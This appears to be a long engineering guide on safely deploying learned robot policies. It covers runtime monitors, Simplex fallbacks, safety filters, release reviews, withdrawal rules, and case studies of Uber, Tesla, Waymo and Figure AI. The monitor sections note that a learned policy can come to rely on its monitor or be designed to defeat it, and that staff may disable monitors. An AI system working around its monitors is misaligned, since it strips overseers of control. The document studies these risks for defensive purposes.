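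A detector that misses 1 approach in 1,000 can't serve as the safety function that machinery standards require. At ten approaches an hour, it misses one every 100 hours, but performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The company can use the detector to choose which policy runs, but needs a separate certified device to stop the robot.

### A runtime monitor with a verified fallback

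The standard design for a separate device of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The fallback can be very simple. For example, Auto GCAS, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), keeps military jets from hitting the ground by rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

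The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. A common rule is to switch when the machine could leave the set of recoverable states before the next check. At 1.5 m/s, the example robot is recoverable if the nearest person is at least 2.58 m away. If the monitor checks every 0.05 s, the gap can shrink by 0.16 m between checks, so the monitor should switch at 2.74 m.

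Another rule, from *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), is to predict the result of the next action and switch to the fallback if that action would take the machine out of the safe region. The fallback then keeps control for a minimum period, called the dwell time, so that the machine settles before the fast controller returns. Without a dwell time, a robot near the boundary could switch back and forth several times a second. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that each use needs its own switching rule, so engineers can't simply copy one from another machine.

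The slow policy is a neural network with an unknown violation rate, so it is not a verified fallback. For the picking robot, a better fallback is to brake along the current path and then stand still. Engineers can calculate and measure how far the robot travels while braking, and the monitor can stop the slow policy in the same way as the fast one. For a humanoid, engineers would also have to verify that it can stop without falling over.

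The fallback also limits performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the switching rule can only be as good as the engineers' description of the recoverable states. If they have verified braking only up to 1 m/s, the monitor has to intervene above that speed even in an empty aisle.

The sensor's range limits speed too. Bansal and colleagues describe a monitor for self-driving cars that checks for obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A simple geometric algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

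y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.3 and b = 0.1 m, the picking robot would be sure to detect a crouching worker 0.7 m tall from no more than 2 m away. The separation formula then gives a top speed of 1.15 m/s, even when the aisle looks empty.

The original version of that monitor can only bring the car to a full stop, which Bansal and colleagues say makes it too conservative. In their new design, the monitor first sends the driving software the constraint that its action violated, and the software generates another action. The monitor overrides the software only if the second action is also unsafe. They prove that this design keeps the car safe as long as the check never approves an unsafe action.

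If the check can make mistakes, asking the policy for another action after each rejection is risky. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a check that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions. If its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one unsafe action is 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after fifty.

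In their solution, the monitor computes the whole set of safe actions without using the policy's proposals. The relevant error rate is then the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. They prove that the safety guarantee holds for every policy, even one designed to defeat the monitor, provided the policy has no other way to control the motors and the engineers have verified the fallback. The company could then retrain the fast policy without repeating the safety argument for the monitor.

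The guarantee requires a very accurate monitor, however, because the error probabilities add up across decisions. At 20 decisions a second, a robot makes 576,000 in an 8-hour shift. To keep the total below 1% per shift, the monitor's average error rate must be below 1 in 58 million decisions.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve with imperfect sensors. Take two situations that require different decisions, such as a shelf with a worker's hand behind a box and the same shelf with no hand. The limit is

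α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the monitor allows an unsafe action, β is the probability that it refuses a useful safe one, and δ measures how different the two situations look to the sensors, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If the box hides the hand completely, δ is 0. A monitor that allows at most one in 1,000 unsafe reaches must then refuse at least 99.9% of the safe reaches that look the same. The company can avoid this only by giving the robot a better view of the shelf or by keeping hands and grippers on separate shelves.

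### Shields and safety filters

A safety filter, also called a shield, changes individual actions instead of handing over control. Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A common method uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. At each step, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

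Here u_policy is the action the policy proposes and u is the action the robot takes. The constraint lets h fall quickly when h is large but ever more slowly as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

For the picking robot, let h be the distance to a worker minus 0.5 m, with γ = 1 per second. If the worker stands still, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 m away and 0.5 m/s from 1 m, and must stop at 0.5 m. To stay within this limit, the robot needs to brake at no more than 1.5 m/s², and it can brake at 2 m/s². With γ = 2 it would need to brake at 3 m/s², which it can't do, so the guarantee would not hold.

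If the worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the limit at 2 m becomes 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If another worker is behind it, there may be no safe action. The guarantee therefore requires an accurate model of how the robot responds to commands, the position and velocity of everyone nearby, and proof that a safe action always exists.

Researchers have tried to meet these requirements in different ways. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) built the constraints into the set of actions the policy can choose from. The method needs the person's velocity and uses a neural network to estimate the distance to the person's body, so errors in that network weaken the guarantee. *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiemel, 2024) simulated actions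 in advance and replaced risky ones with braking. This strictly prevented collisions with fixed obstacles. For moving obstacles, it used a learned risk estimate, which only reduced collisions.

Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff developed a shield for learning robots that work near people. Before each small movement, the shield adds a complete stop to the end of the planned motion and calculates the region the robot could reach before the stop ends, and the region the person could reach in that time. If the two regions overlap, the robot performs the last stop that passed the check. As long as the assumptions about the person and the sensors hold, the robot can't be moving when a person reaches it, because it starts from a standstill and always has a verified stop available.

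In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) then tried to make these stops less frequent. They checked each action before the robot began it and replaced any that might trigger a stop with either a random safe action or a movement to a nearby safe point. In a simulated task with a person and a robot arm, both methods cut the number of stops by a factor of ten. Random replacement didn't reduce performance, and moving to a nearby point reduced it slightly. In the Safety Gym tests, however, the researchers gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle, which a warehouse robot wouldn't have.

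A filter can also make a policy worse at its task. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) tested this with policies trained on human demonstrations. When a barrier-function filter pushed the robot away from a person, the robot often ended up in positions the demonstrations hadn't covered, and the policy couldn't recover. The paper's own filter, PACS, only slows or stops the robot along the path the policy has chosen.

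On a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached for some of them, the policy succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier-function filter. Across three tasks, unfiltered policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time and succeeded in 79% of runs. With PACS, they succeeded in 80% and had no violations. Each combination of task and policy had only 30 runs, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof. The proof holds only if people's speed and acceleration, measurement errors and the arm's deviation from its path all stay within set limits.

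The simulated results were less favourable. An unfiltered policy with its usual controller succeeded in 91% of runs, compared with 69% to 72% with PACS. Most of the loss came from converting the policy's commands into joint movements, since the conversion without the filter had already reduced success to 70%. The company should therefore measure the output of the complete system, including any software it adds to make the filter work.

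### How restrictions can fail in use

Sudden stops are unpleasant for people nearby and hard on the machine, and Thumm and colleagues note that recovery can take a long time. If the monitor stops the picking robot ten times an hour and each stop delays it by 18 seconds, it makes 57 picks an hour instead of 60.

A policy may also learn to rely on the monitor. If the monitor is active during training and always prevents the collision, the policy may receive no penalty for driving straight at people. Suppose a retrained fast policy would commit 400 violations per 1,000 hours without the monitor, instead of 4. A monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 would then let through 400 violations per million hours, 100 times the earlier estimate. The company should count the monitor's interventions during testing and set a limit on their number.

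One remedy is to penalise interventions during training, but the penalty is hard to set. On one simulated task, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while a penalty of 0.1 made the policy avoid interventions so strongly that its performance collapsed.

Unnecessary stops can lead staff to disable the monitor, as happens with other safety devices. Suppose people approach each robot ten times an hour and the monitor stops it unnecessarily on 1% of those occasions. The fleet then has 40,000 unnecessary stops a year, compared with 1,600 that prevent a violation. About 96% of stops are false alarms, so workers may reasonably conclude that the monitor is faulty.

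Engineers can come to the same conclusion. Uber, for example, disabled its test cars' factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. If staff switch off the monitor on 1% of the robots, the fast policy's average rate across the fleet rises from 4 to about 44 violations per million hours. The company should therefore treat frequent false alarms as a safety fault.

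## Run the release review and set the terms for withdrawal

The company now has two policies, a set of possible restrictions and several estimates that may be wrong. In a release review, it decides whether the robots may start work on that basis and what would make it stop them. Self-driving car companies face this decision whenever they change their software. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* claims that no other self-driving car company had published as much detail about how it makes this decision.

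### Waymo's approval process

Waymo judges each release against twelve criteria, which Favarò and colleagues set out. Four of them bear most directly on a choice between a slow policy and a fast one:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Equivalent for the picking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowdowns, and how much they add to predicted collisions | How often the slow policy stops, for how long, and whether it blocks an exit |
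| High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause severe injuries, and how often engineers discover new ones | Behaviour with a hand on the shelf or a head near the arm |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each bug, its cause and whether it is new | The grades of the fast policy's four violations |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service, which can lead Waymo to suspend all or part of it | Violations and complaints after launch |

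The other eight cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification, collision avoidance tests, predicted collision rates, traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, and the management of known risks.

Waymo scores its collision avoidance test scenarios in groups, so a good result in one can offset a bad result in another. A car could do well on average but badly in the few situations likely to kill someone. The high severity assessment covers the most dangerous scenarios separately.

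Each testing method has an owner, who recommends targets and later writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which Waymo (2020) describes as a group of executives from safety, engineering and product, makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to choose targets to suit a particular release.

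At Waymo, no criterion formally outranks the others, and the company seldom judges a release too risky because of one failed indicator. But Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI, would leave less to judgement by requiring a system to meet a threshold on every dimension. Where people's safety is at stake, the lower end of each confidence interval would also have to meet the threshold.

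That rule can reject good releases. If a good release has a 95% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests, it has only a 54% chance of passing them all. The picking robot's company could make a few requirements absolute, such as its limit on serious violations, and weigh the rest together.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is without the unpublished targets. Waymo is also describing its own process, and its staff fill all three tiers. Its goal, the absence of unreasonable risk, may be too modest. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, argues that a product can meet that goal by not being dangerous enough to recall, much as food can be non-toxic without being edible.

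Waymo's reliance on judgement seems to be typical. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine testing experts at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The experts combined requirements, measurements and engineering experience, and had no general threshold for "safe enough". The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts.

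### Approval with conditions

Waymo's Safety Board decides whether a release may operate and under what limits. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. For the picking robot, the equivalents are the permitted aisles and lighting, the number of robots, the total robot-hours and the division of those hours between warehouses.

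Early in 2020, Waymo provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which 5% to 10% (at most 200) had no driver on board. Waymo argues that it can expand gradually because it keeps control of its cars and can detect and fix problems quickly. The picking robot's company has the same advantage while it runs its own fleet, but a manufacturer that sells robots outright may not.

A cap on the number of robots reduces the expected number of injuries but not the risk to each worker near them. Ten robots among 40 workers expose each person to the same risk as 100 robots among 400. The company should tell the first workers exposed what it doesn't yet know about the robots, and let them opt out.

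Regulators can impose similar conditions. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state can limit a self-driving fleet's size, location and speed, and the weather it drives in. Developers of ordinary-sized vehicles must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for commercial deployment. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, because even 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that crashes happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles, while American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles.

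### Safety cases and risk assessments

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. Koopman (2021), who led the standard's development, gives an example in which the claim is that the vehicle avoids pedestrians. The argument is that it detects them and steers around them, or stops if it can't. Tests, analysis and simulations supply the evidence for each part of the argument.

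For the picking robot, one claim might be that the arm always stops before it reaches a worker's hand. To support it, the company has to show that the scanner detects hands, that the arm stops in time and that a scanner fault also stops the arm. Breaking the claim down this way exposes gaps, such as having no evidence that the scanner detects a hand behind a box because nobody has tested it.

UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk, according to its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories. The company must therefore set its own limit, such as one serious injury in ten years. The standard requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor may work for the same company and mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable. The company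 doesn't have to publish the safety case.

Engineers may also write a safety case after the decision and choose only favourable evidence. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this concern in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. At Waymo, one group runs the safety methods, another writes the safety case, and a separate internal reviewer checks for bias. This is better than letting the developers write the safety case, but everyone involved still works for Waymo.

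*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that under European type approval, the manufacturer submits its safety case to a public authority, which decides whether the vehicle may go on the road. A warehouse robot's software updates usually get no such outside approval, so the company's own review must be able to reject them.

An integrator's risk assessment is based on the hazards of a particular workplace. It may therefore include hazards that a general safety case for the robot would miss, such as a gap between a shelf and a pillar that can trap a worker. But it is designed for an installation that changes only occasionally, while a team may retrain a policy every few weeks. The company therefore needs the integrator's assessment for the site, a safety case for the complete system and a review for each release.

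*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, distinguishes what a robot can do from what it is allowed to do. Each robot would need authorisation for a specific task and site, and someone would keep reviewing the evidence. No standards body has adopted the proposal, but the company can easily write its own approvals this way. A policy approved for the picking aisles would then need a new review before it could be used at the loading dock.

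### What to ask a humanoid maker

Buyers of humanoid robots may see a demonstration video before they see a test log. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, warns that a polished demonstration shows what a robot does in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare situations that determine whether it is safe. He quotes a manager at iMerit, a data company, who wants makers to show how they learn from each failure. The advice is sensible, although iMerit has a commercial interest in it.

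Makers also describe safety features, such as Agility's separate safety controller and Neura's controlled collapse. A buyer needs to know how well those features work and how the maker decides to release software. The maker should be able to say how many hours it tested the robot with people within reach, how many violations occurred at each level of severity, how many times the robot fell, what violation rate would block a release, and who by name can stop the fleet. If the maker won't provide this information, the buyer should treat the robot as untested around people and keep it behind a fence.

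### A review for the picking robot

Suppose the team proposes to run the fast policy in empty aisles and the slow policy near people, with a separate certified device to stop the robot. The team has tested this complete system for 6,000 hours without a violation. That is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the system meets the company's limit of 0.5 violations per 1,000 hours. The team's best estimate of the actual rate, based on simulation and near misses, is 0.1 violations per 1,000 hours.

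Before the test began, the company fixed the limit and recorded the date. Each participant now brings evidence and has a defined power:

| Participant | Brings | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engineers | The exact software version, all the candidates they tested and the known faults | Recommend |
| Test engineers | The complete log, including near misses and excluded hours | Declare the evidence incomplete |
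| Head of safety | Severity grades, the hazard analysis and tests of the stopping device | Veto |
| Warehouse manager | The value of the picks, how busy the aisles are and a plan for working without the robots | Recommend |
| Workers' representative | Pickers' reports of close calls, blocked aisles and covered scanners | Delay the decision until the company answers in writing |
| Independent assessor | A comparison of the safety case with the log | Send the case back |
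| Site director | A signed decision with reasons | Approve, restrict or refuse |

The head of safety can block a release but can't approve one alone, and the site director can't overrule the veto. Supporters of a faster policy must show that the company can't recover the picks lost by running the slower one more cheaply, either by retraining or by buying more robots. Supporters of a slower policy must report its stops and blockages as well as its violations.

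The participants should read the documents before the meeting and spend the meeting on questions that could change the decision:

- Would the test support the claim even in ideal conditions? A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends this check because it exposes overconfidence quickly. If all 6,000 hours count in full, they support a limit of 1 violation per 2,000 hours. The team must explain where the other factor of five comes from.
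- How many of the hours had a person nearby, and how many of those were in poor light?
- How many policies did the team test before choosing these two?
- What has changed since the test, including sensors, shelving and software settings?
- Which events did the team leave out of the count, and who agreed?
- What result would have led the team to recommend against release? If nobody can name one, the test had little influence on the recommendation.

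The written decision should identify the software version, the site, the permitted conditions and the cap on robot-hours. It should also list the evidence, the excluded events, any objections and the names of those who decided. An expiry date is useful because aisles and work habits change, and with one the approval continues only if the company deliberately renews it.

### A withdrawal rule

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each one compares a measurement from the product in use with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt. A withdrawal rule also specifies what the company will do when that happens.

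The claim here is 1 violation per 10,000 hours, so the company should expect 0.5 violations in the first 5,000 hours. If the claim is true, the probability of three or more is:

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) = 1.4%

The company can therefore agree to withdraw the system at the third violation. It can check the count every day without raising the 1.4%, because the count never goes down. A third violation within 5,000 hours would also put the recorded rate at at least 0.6 per 1,000 hours, above the company's limit.

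However, the rule often misses a system that is moderately worse than claimed. If the true rate equals the company's limit, which is five times the claimed rate, there is only a 46% chance of three or more violations in 5,000 hours. Later stages of the rollout catch such a system more reliably:

| Robots | Hours in the stage | Withdraw at | Chance of withdrawal at the claimed rate | Chance at the company's limit |
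|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 3 violations | 1.4% | 46% |
| 30 | 15,000 | 5 violations | 1.9% | 87% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 11 violations | 1.4% | 99.9% |

Each robot works 500 hours, or about six and a half weeks, in each stage. If the system is as good as claimed, the company still has about a 5% chance of withdrawing it over all three stages. That risk seems acceptable in exchange for catching a system that is worse than claimed.

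The thresholds have to grow with the fleet's hours. If all 100 robots were running and the company restarted the three-violation rule every 5,000 fleet hours, it would apply the rule 80 times a year. A system that met its claim would then have a 69% chance of being withdrawn at least once in a year.

Starting with ten robots also gives people time to react. Suppose the company takes a week to notice a problem and act on it. At the limit of 0.5 violations per 1,000 hours, ten robots would have about 0.4 more violations in that week, and 100 robots would have about four.

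Serious violations need their own rule. If half of all violations are serious, as in the fast policy's test, a system that meets its claim still has a 22% chance of at least one serious violation in the first 5,000 hours. Permanent withdrawal after a single serious violation would therefore be too strict, but the company should pause the robots in similar aisles until engineers have explained the event. If a robot injures someone, the company should stop the fleet at once, without waiting for statistical analysis.

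Someone must be able to stop the robots without first calling a meeting. Waymo has engineers on call at all hours who can restrict all or part of its fleet, and anyone at the company can report a concern. In the warehouse, any worker should be able to stop a nearby robot, and the shift supervisor should be able to stop all the robots.

The rule also depends on finding the violations. If the robot's sensors miss a person, its log may omit the violation. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 1,000 hours, ten times the claim. With a complete log, the chance of withdrawal in the first stage is 88%, but it falls to 46% if the log records only half the violations. The company can compare a sample of the log with video from fixed cameras to estimate how many violations the log misses.

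Managers will find reasons to avoid withdrawing the policy if doing so would disrupt too much work. At 57 picks an hour, ten robots do the work of about eight pickers, which the company could probably cover with overtime or temporary staff. A hundred robots do the work of 76. If the company has already dismissed those pickers, stopping the fleet would stop most of its orders. It should keep enough people, or an older approved policy, to continue working at a reduced rate.

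Sometimes the company only needs to withdraw the policy from one operating condition. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the cars kept working on city streets (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The freeway ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). The picking robot's company should also ask for proof that a fix works, then restart with ten robots.

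### How reviews go wrong

A team that fails to meet a limit has an incentive to change it. The fast policy, for example, would pass if someone raised the limit to 5 violations per 1,000 hours and ignored the uncertainty in the measured rate. The company can have good reasons to change a limit, such as better data on injuries. It should then record the reason, get the head of safety's agreement and apply the new limit to the next test, leaving the old result as a failure.

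The review is also unreliable if the person responsible for output approves the release. The warehouse manager gets credit for the extra picks, while workers bear most of the risk. Even an honest manager may find the arguments for speed more convincing. Nobody whose bonus depends on picks should make the final decision, and the company shouldn't reward the head of safety for meeting launch dates.

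Engineers can also reclassify violations as noise. One expert interviewed by Song and colleagues described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and were hard to reproduce. Engineers may be tempted to blame such failures on a bad sensor reading and delete them from the record. If the company dismissed two of the fast policy's four violations, the probability that all the counted violations would come from that policy by chance would rise from 6.25% to 25%, leaving little evidence against it.

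Some readings are false, so the company needs a way to remove them. Someone outside the policy team should examine each disputed event without knowing which policy produced it. The report should give the violation count before and after any removals. A violation that nobody can explain should stay in the count.

A series of small concessions is the hardest failure to notice. Reviewers allow one exception because the customer is waiting, then another because the first caused no trouble. Two experts in the same interviews said that limits on time, equipment and schedules can force teams to accept known limitations. If each release is allowed to be 10% worse than the last, eight concessions can make the system more than twice as dangerous as the original, even though no single review approved a large increase.

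The company can prevent this by comparing every release with the original limit as well as the previous version. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date, and the review should add up the risk from all open exceptions. Waymo similarly tracks unresolved risks against deadlines. If an exception expires before the engineers have fixed the problem, the robots should no longer be allowed to work in the conditions it covered.

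## Past decisions and what followed

Few companies have had to explain a choice like this in public. Three of the five cases below involve cars, because American carmakers must report safety defects to the government. The other two involve a humanoid robot and a language model.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber's self-driving test cars sometimes detected dangers that weren't there. To keep the cars from braking violently each time, the company built in a delay it called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the person in the driver's seat took over. The system didn't warn that person when the delay began, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System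 and Pedestrian* (2019).

The delay could also be defended on safety grounds. Needless hard braking makes rear-end collisions more likely, and other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind 25 times in the 18 months before the crash.

Two other choices removed further protection. The software applied maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber also disabled the Volvos' own emergency braking in self-driving mode. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

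That left the operator as the main safeguard, and Uber knew that operators got distracted. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban and dismissed nine. During the same period, it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Operators told investigators they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software was not designed to account for. Nobody at Uber's self-driving division worked solely on assessing such risks, and the head of operations was also the safety manager.

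On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement with each change. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a programmed one-second delay before braking used up most of that time. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

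The NTSB's timeline supports only rough estimates of the effect of the one-second delay. If the car had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the software let braking build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the speed would have been about 22 mph. The car's failure to predict her path for over four seconds probably mattered more than the one-second delay.

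Volvo's factory braking system might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the fatal Uber crash, and the company's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors. The fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, far too few trips to prove a low rate of fatal crashes.

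Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, with two people in the car and a top speed of 25 mph. It had removed the delay, and the software now braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which means it could have solved the conflict between the two systems earlier. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but that may not hold at 45 mph.

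### Tesla's rolling stop, 2020 to 2022

Tesla deliberately let its cars break a traffic rule in ordinary driving. In October 2020, it gave a limited group of owners a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which drives under the owner's supervision. The car could roll through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph. Hill (2022) writes that nobody outside Tesla knows exactly why it included the feature. The likely benefit is a smoother and slightly quicker drive, as it is for the many people who roll through stop signs themselves.

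Tesla had evidently thought about the danger, because the car had to meet seven conditions before rolling through a junction. For example, it had to detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. But those conditions depend on the car's own sensors. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the car rolls through, whereas a full stop would give both sides another second or two to notice each other.

Tesla itself chose to allow rolling stops, although they broke the law in most states, as Green Car Reports points out. The feature stayed in use for 15 months. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, records that Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* calls the recall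 proactive.

The recall covered 53,822 cars, according to NHTSA (2022), and Tesla disabled the rolling-stop feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but this is weak evidence that the feature was safe without a count of the rolling stops.

A year after removing the feature, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 vehicles with the same software. Fortune (2023) reports that the reasons again included incomplete stops, as well as driving straight on from turn-only lanes.

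The equivalent for the picking robot would be to let the arm exceed its permitted speed near a shelf whenever the camera detects no hand. The limit would then be only as reliable as the camera, even if the engineers described the exception as sensible. If the law sets the limit, the company has no authority to make the exception.

### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Waymo's cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, as a result, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus. The car could then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

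The features had been in earlier releases without causing this behaviour, so Waymo may have had little reason to expect it. In the first known violation, on 22 September in Atlanta, a driverless car stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off. A media report of the incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation in October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet had very probably done this before, given that it was covering two million miles a week.

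Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the whole fleet had it by 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board, which also approves releases, decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

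Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks and to no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is one citation per 1.2 million miles. But miles are a poor measure of exposure here, because the fault could appear only near a stopped school bus. If a car met one every 10,000 miles, the fleet would have had about 1,400 encounters and received a citation in 1 of every 120. Citations also understate the number of violations, since a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees or films it.

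The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. The district's police chief told WSMV that Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk and declined (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). The district's lawyer wrote in a letter that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software (quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those cars may not have received the update by then.

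Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that overall figure is right, it doesn't address the district's request, which concerned one dangerous situation at predictable times. Those times, three hours on each of 180 school days, make up about 6% of the hours in a year. Waymo could reply that human drivers would have replaced its cars during those hours, and that they pass school buses too.

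An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 supports both sides. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. Its software then prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The recall had dealt with a different fault. This time the error was the remote worker's, so a company that relies on people as a fallback has to test them too.

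The regulator reopened the matter on 9 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under examination happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, and that the regulator will assess whether the correction was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

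If that is true, it is good evidence of progress. At the previous autumn's rate, the fleet would have received about 30 citations in the school weeks between April and early November. The comparison assumes that police and bus cameras were as likely to catch a violation as before.

When Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might drive into closed construction zones on freeways, it limited freeway driving until a remedy was ready, according to NHTSA. It could also have limited driving during school hours in Austin while it worked on a fix.

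### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI is an American company that builds general-purpose humanoid robots. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Figure denies his allegations about the robots and his dismissal.

A worker fired by Figure AI claims that the company dismissed several of his concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The gain he describes is an earlier launch rather than a faster robot.

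He says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to the blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, the complaint alleges that the Figure 02 model produced more than enough force to do so in testing. That would be far above the contact forces permitted for robots that work beside people. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Press accounts give its size as either a quarter or three quarters of an inch.

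Gruendel blames the company's leadership. Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing* reports his claim that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan, then weakened it after a major funding round. Investors valued the company at $39 billion that September, two months before the suit (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Figure dismissed Gruendel that September too, days after he made what his lawyers call his most direct and best documented complaints (Newsio, 2025, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*).

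Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will contest the suit. No court had ruled on either version when these reports appeared, days after the filing.

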